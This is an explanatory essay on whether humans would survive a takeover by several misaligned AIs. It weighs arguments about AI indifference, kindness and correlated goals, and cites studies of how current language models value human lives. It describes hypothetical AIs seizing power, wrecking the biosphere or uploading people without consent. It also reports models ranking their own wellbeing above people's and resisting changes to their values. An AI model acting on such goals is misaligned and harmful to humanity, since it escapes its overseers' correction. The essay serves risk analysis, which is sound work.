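# Would humans survive a takeover by many AIs? The chance that one of them pays to keep people alive

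## What is being estimated, and why indifferent AIs would kill people

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain effectively all power over the world against the wishes of humans. Researchers who study the risk disagree about how likely a takeover is and whether the people alive at the time would survive it. Part of the disagreement about survival depends on how many AIs end up in charge.

Suppose that several AIs with different goals come to share power. One view is that people are more likely to survive if there are more of these AIs. Keeping people alive would use up little of what the AIs stand to gain, so a single AI that cares about people might be enough, provided that it gives up the resources or advantage needed to protect them. An AI that does this is a payer, and the more AIs there are, the more chances there are that one of them is a payer. The opposing view is that having more AIs makes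 survival less likely, because AIs that share power are also rivals. An AI that slows its factories to spare people falls behind the AIs that don't, and if it falls far enough behind, it can no longer influence what happens to anybody.

A version of the hopeful view also appears in writing about human rulers. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* raises the possibility that just one powerholder with the right values could bring outsized benefits. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this hope for AIs in *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that if developers could make one AI in ten good, the good ones might strike a deal that wins humanity a tenth of the universe. But they think developers are nowhere near being able to make even one AI in ten care about people in the right way, so a thousand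 AIs would have a thousand strange goals and none would spend resources on keeping people alive. In a comment on Soares's 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, instead named conflict between powerful AIs as the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Moving a few days faster gains the AIs as a group almost nothing in the long run, but it can win one of them a much larger share.

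### One AI in charge, or several

A misaligned AI is one whose goals seriously conflict with what its developers intended. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, September 2025) defines a takeover as misaligned AIs holding effectively all the power of the civilisation that began on Earth, with no human group controlling them. This excludes a dictator with an obedient AI army. The definition also excludes cases where the AIs acquired their power by compensating humans for it and largely keeping their side of the deals, and futures in which digital descendants of humans, such as emulated minds, hold a good part of the power.

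In a single-AI takeover, one AI, or a set of copies that act as one, controls everything. For example, a laboratory's AI might learn to improve itself some months before any competitor's does, break into the competitors' computers, sabotage their training runs, and then run the world's factories and armies through millions of copies of itself. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) cites *AI 2027* as a recent example of this kind of scenario, in which a fictional American company's AI either takes over alone or forms a coalition with its Chinese counterpart and splits the world. Two AIs that merge into one agent count as a single AI, but two that divide the world and keep separate goals are the smallest possible case of a takeover by many AIs.

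That alternative is a multipolar takeover, after which several AIs with different goals share power and none can dictate to the rest. For example, four companies might lose control of their systems within the same season. Each AI has its own data centres, robots and weapons, none can defeat the other three, and they agree on how to divide territory and the resources beyond Earth. The 2026 essay distinguishes a small oligopoly like this from a world of almost countless AIs that copy themselves up to the limit of the available energy. Game theory suits the oligopoly, while economics and evolutionary biology are better tools for studying the large population. An oligopoly may become a large population if the first few AIs make many successors.

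Whether one AI or many take over depends largely on timing. *The polarity problem* suggests, as a first approximation, that the first power-seeking AI will probably end up alone if it gathers power quickly compared with the lag before a second one appears. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* adds a more precise condition, that a self-improving AI must double its capability in much less time than its lead lasts. If each new generation takes three to six months to train, an AI with a lead of a few months gets through only one or two generations before the others catch up, so close races favour a multipolar outcome.

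Every probability from here on is conditional on a takeover. A 60 per cent chance of survival means that humans survive in sixty of every hundred worlds where AIs have taken over. It does not measure how likely a takeover is.

### The argument from indifference

Soares assumes an AI with far more than human abilities and no feeling about humans either way, and asks what it would do with the things people depend on. Soares borrows Yudkowsky's answer, that a person is "made of atoms which it can use for something else". The AI could also use the energy in forests and fields. Soares says that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times the energy that falls on it as sunlight in a day, but warns that this is an old figure from memory. More energy early on would help the AI progress faster and so reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range.

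An indifferent AI would take the energy in Earth's living matter as long as this yields more energy than collecting it uses, even though the rest of the solar system holds vastly more, because it can take both. Even an AI that never touched the surface could kill everyone by enclosing the sun in solar collectors and letting the Earth freeze. Still, by Soares's own figure, the living matter would yield only as much energy as ten days of sunlight, and only once. That is enough to motivate an AI that puts no value at all on what it destroys, but perhaps not an AI that values it even slightly.

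Soares also argues that AIs would kill people to prevent them from building another superintelligence, which might be a real threat, because killing them is easier than watching them all forever. This argument is weaker. One reader pointed out that wrecking human technology would work just as well, since eight billion people without industry could not build a rival soon, although most of them would starve without supply chains. Christiano thought that an advanced civilisation could make itself safe from humans using very few resources. The argument is strongest for the period just after a takeover, when the AIs in charge are not yet far ahead.

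Christiano also thought that Soares had put the weight in the wrong place. The likeliest way for careless AIs to kill people, in Christiano's view, is neither harvesting them nor dimming the sun but ruining their habitat through industrial expansion, the very fast growth of factories, energy use and space colonisation that AIs might carry out after a takeover. Basic physics supports this. Nearly all the energy that an industry uses ends up as heat, and a switch to carbon-free sources such as nuclear power does not change that. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, work out the warming from a simple balance between the heat that reaches a planet's surface and the heat that leaves it:

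ΔT / T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) S))^(1/4) − 1

Here ΔT is the warming, T₀ the starting temperature (288 kelvin for Earth), Q the waste heat per square metre, S the sunlight at the top of the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre) and A the share of that sunlight the planet reflects (about 0.3). Human industry now gives off about 0.04 watts per square metre, which is negligible. According to Balbi and Lingam, a rapid warming of about 6 kelvin might be enough to cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity, and with a warming of about 42 kelvin the planet starts to lose its oceans.

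The formula gives roughly 20 watts per square metre for 6 kelvin of warming, or 500 times today's output, and roughly 170 watts for 42 kelvin, or about 4,300 times. These increases are only nine and twelve doublings. At the industrial era's 2 per cent annual growth, nine doublings take a little over three centuries. An industry that doubled every year would reach the 6-kelvin level in nine years and the level at which the oceans are lost about three years later. The formula gives the temperature at which the planet eventually settles, and the oceans would lag behind by some years. Solar panels on the ground heat the planet less than reactors do, but the difference allows fewer than two further doublings before warming reaches 6 kelvin. Humans would have to stop well short of these limits because they need the biosphere, but machines that can work in the heat or move elsewhere have no such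 reason to stop.

All of this applies even if there are several AIs. When a reader objected that Soares had assumed a single ruler, another answered that several AIs could agree to split the universe, and what they gained from dismantling the biosphere, while leaving humanity out of the negotiations. A third compared them to colonial powers, which fought one another constantly and still subdued the peoples they met. Several indifferent AIs are in one respect more dangerous than one. A lone AI might have no interest in rapid growth, but with several, as Greenblatt notes, expansion goes ahead even if only some of them want it, unless the others reach an agreement with them or fight them.

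Redwood Research's notes list two reasons besides industrial expansion that AIs may kill large numbers of people: doing so may help them seize or keep power, and an AI may actively want to kill or remake people. An AI with a very slight concern for humans could be enough to prevent the damage from expansion, but it would probably do little to prevent killing during the takeover itself. A larger number of rogue AIs adds to that danger because it makes it more likely that one of them would gain from a catastrophe such as a pandemic.

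The argument from indifference is sound if AIs would be indifferent to people, but Soares insisted several times in the discussion that the post does not try to show that they would be. The post also includes an example of how caring can make a difference. Horses lost their economic use when the car arrived, and their numbers fell dramatically, but some are still here because some people like having them around.

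### What counts as survival

People who expect the same events can give very different estimates of survival because they count different things as death. Greenblatt counts a person as dead if AIs, without the person's informed consent, change them in a way they would consider as bad as death or turn them into somebody extremely different. Rewiring everybody's brain so that they approve of the AI would be an example. Uploading, which means scanning a brain and running it as a simulation on a computer, counts as death if the person would object to it on reflection, but not if they consent to it or would accept it on reflection.

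Greenblatt uses "extinction" to mean that every human is dead in this sense within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. The window is long enough to include cases where AIs let people live out their lives but prevent births. The definition excludes cases where humanity chooses, with full information, to end or to become something else. A few survivors are enough to avoid extinction, however many others have died. Greenblatt can therefore put the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent and still expect about half of all people to die.

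AIs might move a million people into sealed shelters on a ruined Earth, scan the other eight billion without asking, destroy their bodies, and run the scans in pleasant simulated towns. On Greenblatt's definitions, humanity would not be extinct. Hardly anyone would count as dead if the scanned people turned out to be content with what happened, but more than 99.9 per cent of humanity would if they were horrified by it. Soares would call it the death of eight billion people in either case, because he counts the destruction of the body as death even if a machine runs the scan afterwards. The difference matters because uploads may need fewer resources than living bodies, so an AI with only a faint concern for humans may prefer uploading, the option on which people disagree most.

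Survival here means avoiding extinction in Greenblatt's sense, meaning that some humans live on in the open, in shelters, or as uploads that they accept. A scan that nobody runs does not count. The share of people who die needs its own estimate.

People kept alive in a shelter at the mercy of AIs would count as survivors, but they would have lost any say over their future and nearly everything that civilisation might have become. Greenblatt and Soares both regard that loss as enormous even if nobody dies, and Christiano cares a lot about whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation, not just about whether people die. For all three, the odds of survival make little difference to how hard one should work to prevent a takeover. The estimate still matters to anyone who cares far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, and another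 participant in the discussion replied that this describes most people.

### The questions in order

To reach an estimate for a multipolar takeover, a person has to answer six questions.

1. How likely is it that any one misaligned AI cares about humans enough to pay for their survival?
2. How much does each further AI add to the chance of a payer, given the correlation between AIs, meaning the degree to which they share goals because they share training data, methods or ancestors?
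3. What does it cost to keep people alive, and do rivals leave a payer enough slack, meaning resources that it can spend on things other than growth and defence without losing its position?
4. Does concern for humans last under selection, the process by which AIs better at gaining resources and making successors come to outnumber the others?
5. Can a payer protect people from a holdout, an AI that refuses an agreement to spare humans or breaks it?
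6. How do these answers combine into a single probability, when several of them depend on one another?

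## How likely one AI is to care enough about humans

Greenblatt estimates that sparing people would take less than a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually reach. The chance that any one AI would use those resources to keep people alive therefore depends on whether it cares about them even very slightly, and on whether such slight concern would change what it does.

### Christiano's argument from human kindness

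Christiano set out the main argument for hope in 2023, in reply to another of Soares's posts. He defines "kindness" as the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping weak existing agents get what they want. Being kind to cows in this sense means helping the existing cows get what they want. Enjoying how they look doesn't count, because somebody who cared only about that could replace them with something prettier.

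Humans are the only intelligent species anyone has observed, and they have some of this kindness. People kill cows because they gain something substantial from it, but Christiano thinks humanity would spend far more than a millionth of its resources on the wishes of whatever weak creatures exist. His estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it describes humanity collectively, so a generous minority could account for most of the spending. Even a millionth would be a thousand times the share needed to keep humans alive. As Christiano reads them, Yudkowsky and Soares are about 90 per cent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources this way, which is less than a millionth of his estimate for humanity.

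Christiano adds that agents with messy preferences have many chances to end up with some concern for humans. Suppose that an AI's goals consist of a thousand separate drives, each with a one in a thousand chance of including concern for existing people. If the drives are independent, the chance that at least one includes it is about 63 per cent. If they share a single source, so that either all of them include it or none do, the chance is 0.1 per cent. Christiano also thinks that evolution or training would do almost nothing to remove such a small concern, because acting on it takes so few resources.

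Most objections try to explain why humans would be unusual. One is that people may have singled out kindness only because humans happen to have it, as if they expected AIs to enjoy art because humans do. Christiano replies that kindness is different, because any species about to build a powerful AI, kind or not, would want to know whether the AI would spare it.

According to Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from about ten accidents. For example, early humans traded favours, lived mostly among allies, could not keep exact track of who was related to whom, and used empathy to predict one another. On this view, evolved aliens might have a 5 per cent chance of being kind, and AIs almost none. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same list. He argues that if ten causes each add a little kindness, another type of mind will probably have other causes that do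 the same, and that a total of many small contributions varies less than one that depends on a single cause.

Training could make AIs kind, since developers train them to imitate people, who are kind, and reward them for treating people well. Yudkowsky expects this to produce something that resembles kindness only while training lasts. He compares it to evolution, which rewarded good nutrition and reproduction but produced creatures that like ice cream and use condoms. Christiano replies that human kindness came from weaker pressures than those in AI training and still outlasted the conditions that produced it.

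Christiano at first found one objection compelling. Evolution shaped people's feelings before they were smart enough to calculate when kindness would benefit them. Developers keep optimising an AI as it becomes smarter, so training could replace a general feeling of kindness with calculation. Christiano thinks this matters only if kindness is a disadvantage in training, but grants that an AI would stop being kind if its developers trained it for long enough on cases where kindness is a serious liability.

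The argument is a good reason not to be nearly certain that AIs would have no concern for humans at all. It supports any particular probability much less strongly, because it relies on evidence from a single species and on guesses about how training shapes goals.

### Caring in a way that keeps people alive

Soares accepts that people might have an enjoyable future if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way. But he thinks most of the many ways to care about weak creatures would not preserve the people who exist now. For example, an AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up, and an AI that granted wishes might leave alive only the people who wished carefully.

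Soares doubts that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if the same money could help them develop into creatures that understand friendship. Someone with this attitude cares about fish but would still change them.

Yudkowsky and Soares develop the point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the online supplement to their book. They see picking up a preference for every idea one encounters as a human quirk, and doubt that AIs will do this with the ideas in their training data. Even if an AI did pick up a preference for free people getting what they want, its other preferences would distort this one. People who want to conserve nature would still remove child-killing mosquitoes and agonising parasites if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would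 probably want to change them too.

They also list ways in which an AI could care about people and get it wrong:

- It grants any wish within a small budget, and humanity dies the first time somebody wishes for that.
- It keeps people apart so that they cannot kill each other, and most of them ruin their own minds or lives with badly chosen wishes.
- It holds humanity to the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
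- It counts all animals nearly equally and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them.
- It scans everybody's brain and leaves the scans alone in a simulation, where the first person to master the controls becomes a permanent dictator.

Yudkowsky and Soares use these cases to show that slight caring rarely leads to a wonderful future. Survival requires less. People held to the morals of the 2020s would be alive, and so would people in separate enclosures, at least those whose minds survived their wishes. The careless wish-granter would kill everyone, and the friend of nematodes probably would too. Greenblatt's definitions also count heavy editing and unwanted scanning as death. The variety of ways an AI could care therefore greatly reduces the chance of survival, but not nearly to zero.

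Christiano replied that ordinary kindness includes trying something else when the creatures you want to help hate what you propose. An AI could notice that people do not want to die without having a full theory of what they would want after long reflection. Another participant pointed out that an AI unsure of how to help could always leave people alone. Soares remained sceptical that AIs would treat people well, but he moved somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep existing humans alive and warp them instead of killing them. He accepted that this possibility has a probability of at least one in a thousand.

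Another worry is that the concept of kindness may stop making sense once a much smarter mind thinks it through. Someone in an earlier age might have expected future humans to keep honouring the gods of the sky, but people stopped because they no longer believed those gods existed, not because they had become harsher. Similarly, an AI might decide that "existing weak agents" is a confused category and that it would be kinder to make new and better beings out of the same matter. Others in the discussion replied that an AI with some kindness would foresee this and avoid changing itself in ways that it would now find horrifying. That reply works only if the AI is cautious about self-modification from the start.

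### A slight preference or a fixed share

Even an AI that prefers living humans to dead ones may not use its resources to keep them alive. A reader of Greenblatt's notes compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples.

Suppose that AIs could reach a billion galaxies and that sparing people would delay them enough to lose one. Take an AI that values outcomes in proportion to their size, with the score

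U = G + v

Here G is the number of galaxies the AI gets, and v is the value it places on human survival, measured in galaxies. If people die, v drops out and the score is 1,000,000,000. If the AI spares them, the score is 999,999,999 + v. It therefore spares people only if v is greater than 1, no matter how small a part of the total one galaxy is. A galaxy holds about a hundred billion stars, so an AI that valued living humanity as highly as a million stars would have a v of only 0.00001, and it would let everybody die.

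Now take an AI for which each further galaxy matters less than the one before, with the score

U = ln G + k

where ln is the natural logarithm and k is the value of human survival on this new scale. Losing one galaxy in a billion lowers ln G by about one billionth, so the AI pays if k is greater than one billionth. Doubling its galaxies would add about 0.69 to its score. Human survival therefore needs to matter to this AI only one seven-hundred-millionth as much as a doubling of everything it owns. An AI that simply set aside a hundred-millionth of its wealth for people would also pay, since it would have ten galaxies to spend on something that costs one.

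The two kinds of AI also respond differently to having more resources. If sparing people always takes a billionth of the total, the AI with the logarithmic score makes the same choice whether it can reach a thousand galaxies or a trillion. The AI that counts galaxies becomes less willing to spare people as the total grows, because a billionth of the total becomes a larger amount.

Greenblatt replied that this objection concerns a different kind of caring. He uses "slight caring" to mean being willing to give up between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources, even after learning that one is extremely rich. He agrees that an AI that cares only about the final arrangement of matter would not keep humans alive, but says people often do not think this way. Even fairly strict utilitarians, who judge acts by how much total good they bring about, would probably not kill everybody on Earth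 to gain a galaxy, or kill aliens for their resources when sparing them would require giving up so little.

Under this definition, any AI that cares will spend resources to keep people alive, but fewer AIs count as caring. The disagreement is then about how common such AIs would be. The reader who raised the objection thought that spending in fixed shares describes humans and parliaments well but AIs trained by reinforcement learning badly. Another reader thought that human insensitivity to scale would make a superintelligence worse at many other things, so training would tend to remove it. Greenblatt considers it plausible, though not certain, that some AIs would have preferences that are not simply proportional to size. A third participant pointed out that even an AI that gives away resources in small shares might have a great many causes to choose from, and might not choose people.

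The same reader also warned against inferring long-run behaviour from quick answers, which are what most tests of AIs' values record. Suppose an AI chooses at random, in proportion to how much it likes each option, and picks "preserve Earth" one time in ten. If preserving Earth takes three separate decisions and the AI chooses afresh each time, it preserves Earth only one time in a thousand.

### Tests of how current models value human lives

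Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of short descriptions of the world, drawn from a set of 500, and asked which they would prefer. The models could answer only A or B. The researchers asked about pairs repeatedly and in both orders, and then fitted a score to each description. The score is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the chance that a model prefers x to y is

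P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If two means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model should prefer the better option about 92 per cent of the time. The larger the model, the better such scores matched its choices. In the largest models, the chance that three outcomes formed a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x, was below 1 per cent.

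The scores can also be used to calculate exchange rates, meaning how much of one good has the same score as a given amount of another. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These results are disturbing, but they do not imply that the model is indifferent to people. A model that ranks its own welfare above a stranger's may still place a small positive value on the stranger's life, and Christiano's argument requires only that.

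The wording of the question may explain some of the results. The question presents the options as observations and asks which implied state of the world the model would prefer, so a model might treat news about deaths in a country as information about that country's health care. A critic reran part of the test with different wording and found that GPT-4o and its smaller version had much weaker preferences for some nationalities or religions over others. With the new wording, the smaller model chose saving lives over receiving 30 dollars in more than 99.9 per cent of cases.

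Exchange rates also change with the task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to compare 50 outcomes with no setting and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Rankings within the categories of human life and self-preservation were among the least stable. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared preventing an AI from modifying itself with preventing one death in each of seven world regions. It ranked the AI outcome higher for six regions when writing a school essay, for two when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

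A shift of two or three times would matter a great deal if such a model were allocating medicine, but it matters much less here. An AI that cares a thousand times more than it needs to would still keep people alive if a change of setting cut its concern to a third. The more serious implication is that a model may have no single set of values to carry into a takeover.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models respond sensibly when the stakes rise. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most worth choosing, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A consistent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. On average, the models passed this strict test in 59.5 per cent of cases, and larger models did not reliably do better. Models were most consistent on statements about life and species,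 passing in 68 per cent of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 89 per cent with it. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached 100 per cent in this category when it reasoned first. The models' preferences about life therefore seem to be among their more consistent ones, but this doesn't show that those preferences are strong.

The tests provide less evidence about whether models value things in proportion to their size. Mazeika and colleagues found that a model's score for a good often rose with its quantity in a way that closely fit a logarithmic curve, the favourable case in the galaxy example. But according to *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models' reported feelings about gains and losses follow a strongly curved scale when they rate each outcome alone and a nearly straight one when they compare outcomes. If the shape of the curve depends on how the question is asked,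 it is poor evidence of how a later AI would weigh a planet against a galaxy.

Models' choices also change when they play a role. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cast twelve older models as androids in dilemmas based on the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. When the choice was between an android and a human, every model saved the human in at least 94 per cent of trials. When the android had to shoot another android to get information that would help keep humans safe, seven of the twelve refused more often than not, and GPT-4o mini refused every time. A person might also refuse to kill a bystander for information, so these refusals don't show indifference to humans. They suggest that these models are influenced by rules such as "do not kill" as well as by the size of the benefit. Such a rule could protect people from an AI that would otherwise decide only by the size of the benefit.

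In all these tests about human lives, the models chose between descriptions or played a fictional part, and nothing real depended on their answers. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real choices because it had 20 models carry out the tasks they picked. The models avoided tedious work and questions where an honest answer would be helpful but unwelcome. The tasks didn't involve decisions about human lives, but a model that avoids giving honest, unwelcome answers may also describe itself as kinder than it is.

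The gap between today's models and an AI that could take over the world is a larger problem. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that kind behaviour in training shows little about what an AI would do once it had far more options. Mazeika and colleagues provide weak evidence against this view. They found that larger models were more opposed to future changes in their own values, so an AI that started with some concern for people might try to keep it. Overall, the tests make it more likely that an AI would place some value on human life, but they provide almost no evidence on whether it would give up part of its expansion to keep people alive.

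### Sparing humans for a reward

An AI might also spare people because it expects somebody else to reward it. The Redwood Research notes mention aliens that the AI may meet later and that may want humans alive. They also mention acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. Humans in another branch of history who kept control of their AIs could be partners in such a trade. The AI might also suspect that it is in a simulation and that whoever runs it will reward good treatment of humans. An AI with only these motives would not care about people. It would protect them only while it expected a reward, and would deliver whatever the other party wanted, which might be a stored brain scan rather than a living person. The reward also depends on facts about the outside world that are the same for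 every AI, so adding more AIs would raise the chance of survival by less than if each had its own chance of caring. Greenblatt guesses that about 60 per cent of the case for a small motive comes from such trades and 40 per cent from caring. An AI that expects only a reward does not count as one that cares enough about humans, but the people it spared would still be alive, so the final estimate has to count it separately.

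### Estimates for a single AI

Greenblatt gives an 85 per cent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 30 per cent chance that the motive would be large enough for them to spend more than a thousandth of their resources on it. Both figures include motives that come from outsiders' rewards. In the later discussion, he gave about a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough about humans in themselves, apart from such rewards, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources. Christiano thought that the objections could lower the chance of kindness to about 50 per cent or somewhat lower, but not to zero. A reader of the Redwood Research notes gave only about a 1 per cent chance that concern picked up in training would be a sufficient motive, and at most 10 to 15 per cent for all motives together.

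The reader's reason is that these odds are conditional on a takeover. Training good enough to make an AI still care about people once it is superintelligent would probably have prevented the takeover. So these AIs are not a fair sample of all AIs, and tests of ordinary models will tend to overstate how kind the AIs that take over would be. This is a good reason to lower the estimate, but not to 1 per cent. An AI can be too ambitious to obey its developers and still have some concern for the people around it, as many ambitious humans do.

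Splitting the question into three steps shows where the estimates differ. The figures below are illustrative, and each assumes that the earlier steps hold.

| | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI has some lasting concern for existing people | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| The concern takes a form that keeps them alive | 20% | 60% | 70% |
| The AI gives up a small share of its wealth for it | 25% | 50% | 60% |
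| **The AI would pay** | **1%** | **18%** | **34%** |

The pessimistic column gives a result close to the reader's 1 per cent, and the optimistic column gives one close to Greenblatt's 35 per cent. The tests of current models bear mostly on the first row and give a reason to doubt a figure as low as 20 per cent for it. We have hardly any evidence for the other two rows beyond the human example, and changing both from the optimistic to the pessimistic figures cuts the result from 34 to 4 per cent.

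## How much the chance rises with the number of AIs

Suppose that each of n AIs has the same chance p of caring enough to pay for human survival, and that learning whether one of them cares reveals nothing about the others. The chance that none of them cares is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 10 per cent, the chance that at least one AI cares is 10 per cent with one AI, 41 per cent with five and 88 per cent with twenty. Each further AI adds less than the one before, because it makes a difference only if none of the earlier ones cares. The second AI adds 9 percentage points, the fifth 6.6 and the twentieth 1.4.

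The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein make a similar argument in *The polarity problem*. They compare a single superintelligence that has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values with a large population of AIs in which about 10 per cent share them, and tentatively conclude that humans are safer with the population. But they think survival may take a "critical mass" of friendly AIs, whereas the formula requires only one payer. If protecting people took two payers, the chance of finding them among five AIs would be only 8 per cent, slightly worse than the 10 per cent chance with one AI in sole charge. Among twenty AIs, the chance would be 61 per cent. The formula also leaves out the harm that additional AIs might do.

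### Correlation and doubt

The AIs would probably not be independent. Companies train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so whatever makes one AI indifferent to people could make all of them indifferent. A simple way to include this is to suppose that with chance w all the AIs share one outcome, so that either all of them care or none does, and that otherwise each has its own independent chance. Then

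P = wp + (1 − w)(1 − (1 − p)^n)

If w is 0.7 and p is 10 per cent, the chance that at least one of five AIs cares is 0.07 + 0.3 × 0.41, or 19 per cent, about the same as for two independent AIs. With twenty AIs it is 33 per cent. It can't exceed 37 per cent however many AIs there are, because in the other 63 per cent of cases they all share the same indifference. In this model w is also the ordinary correlation coefficient between any two of the AIs. With w at 0.7, learning that one AI cares would raise the chance that another does from 10 to 73 per cent.

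Uncertainty about p has the same effect. The LessWrong post *Sufficiently many Godzillas as an alignment strategy* asked readers to compare a single AI that has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned and larger groups in which exactly a tenth of the AIs are aligned. One commenter replied that many people who give a figure of 10 per cent mean there is a 10 per cent chance that all the AIs will be aligned and a 90 per cent chance that none will. On this view, ordinary training either produces aligned AIs or it doesn't, and the 10 per cent expresses ignorance about which is true. That amounts to setting w at 1, in which case additional AIs don't raise the chance.

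Less extreme doubt about p still changes the answer a lot. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent, as a pessimist might think, or 30 per cent. The correct method is to apply the first formula to each value and then average the results. With five AIs, the formula gives 0.5 per cent for the lower value and 83 per cent for the higher, so the answer is 42 per cent. Putting the average p, about 15 per cent, into the formula would instead give 56 per cent. With twenty AIs, the correct figure is 51 per cent, but using the average p would give 96 per cent.

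| Chance that at least one AI cares | 1 AI | 5 AIs | 20 AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 10%, independent | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| p = 10%, w = 0.7 | 10% | 19% | 33% |
| p equally likely to be 0.1% or 30% | 15% | 42% | 51% |
| p = 0.1%, independent | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |

If the pessimist is right, the chance that at least one of a hundred AIs cares is still less than 10 per cent. Adding AIs most increases the chance of getting one that cares when p is neither tiny nor close to 1.

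### The reply that more AIs do not help

In their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that more AIs would raise the chance, as in their example where one AI in ten is good. But they object that p, the chance that any given AI would keep people alive, is tiny. When p is small, it takes roughly 0.7/p independent AIs to have an even chance that at least one would do so. That means about seven AIs if p is 10 per cent, seven hundred if it is 0.1 per cent, and seven hundred thousand if it is one in a million.

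Their explanation for the low odds also implies a strong correlation. They blame the way developers "grow" AIs through training instead of designing their goals, and every leading company does this. The AIs could therefore want very different things and still all have no use for people. A multipolar takeover would be some evidence for a shared cause, because several companies would have had to lose control of their AIs at around the same time.

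Yudkowsky and Soares are right that adding AIs cannot make up for a tiny p. But they are discussing a flourishing future, and p should be higher for bare survival. Their reply is therefore a stronger argument against expecting a good future than against expecting some humans to live.

### What counts as a separate AI

The chance depends heavily on what counts as a separate AI. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reports an upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. These agents would be copies of a much smaller number of models, and copies start out with the same goals, so w is close to 1 for them. It would therefore be a mistake to count each agent as a separate AI in the first formula, which would then make it practically certain that at least one would pay to keep people alive, even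 if p were one in a hundred million.

It may not be exactly 1, since a copy that has run a mine for ten years could develop different preferences from one that has run a hospital. Trhlik and colleagues found that a model's preferences shift with the task it is doing, but some of these shifts were common to all five models they tested. The researchers asked which of two countries had, for example, cooler people or a more interesting culture. All five models favoured the Global South more than usual when they were writing a video script, and the Global North more than usual when the question came with no setting. Different circumstances may therefore make copies less alike without producing the independent chances that the first formula requires.

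Successive versions of one company's model share data and methods, and an older version may write some of the training material for a newer one. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, ran the same tests on models from many developers. Whether a model held its position under pressure depended on its generation, and how it did so depended on its developer, so a new version can resemble rival models in the first respect and its predecessors in the second.

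Models can also pick up preferences from each other's output. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with, for example, cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student sometimes came to prefer cats too, although its training data never mentioned them. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports the same effect with ordinary prose. Training on a teacher's paraphrases raised a student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the paraphrased text expressed dislike of that animal.

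Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a cheap training method that adjusts a small set of added weights. Gisler and colleagues are concerned about developers whose models generate their own training data, so the finding matters more for successive versions of one model than for rival models. If the effect occurs in ordinary training, a slight concern for people, or a lack of it, could pass from one version to the next without the developer noticing.

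Counting one AI per company is a better starting point than counting agents or versions. *Not a Monolith* (2026) compared the strategies that models from four Chinese companies produced for games of cooperation. On one measure, the Chinese and Western averages were both about 5 per cent, but the Chinese companies differed from each other by up to 8 percentage points. The paper concludes that behaviour varies by lab rather than by country.

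### How alike different companies' models are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the two used several identical phrases in their ads for the same phone case. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data sources, or training data written by other models, could explain such overlaps.

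These numbers are less dramatic than they look, because much of the similarity comes from answering the same request. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers from 43 of the same models. A similarity of 0.8 is far above the typical value for answers to unrelated requests, about 0.11. It is much closer to the typical value of 0.70 to 0.72 for two answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

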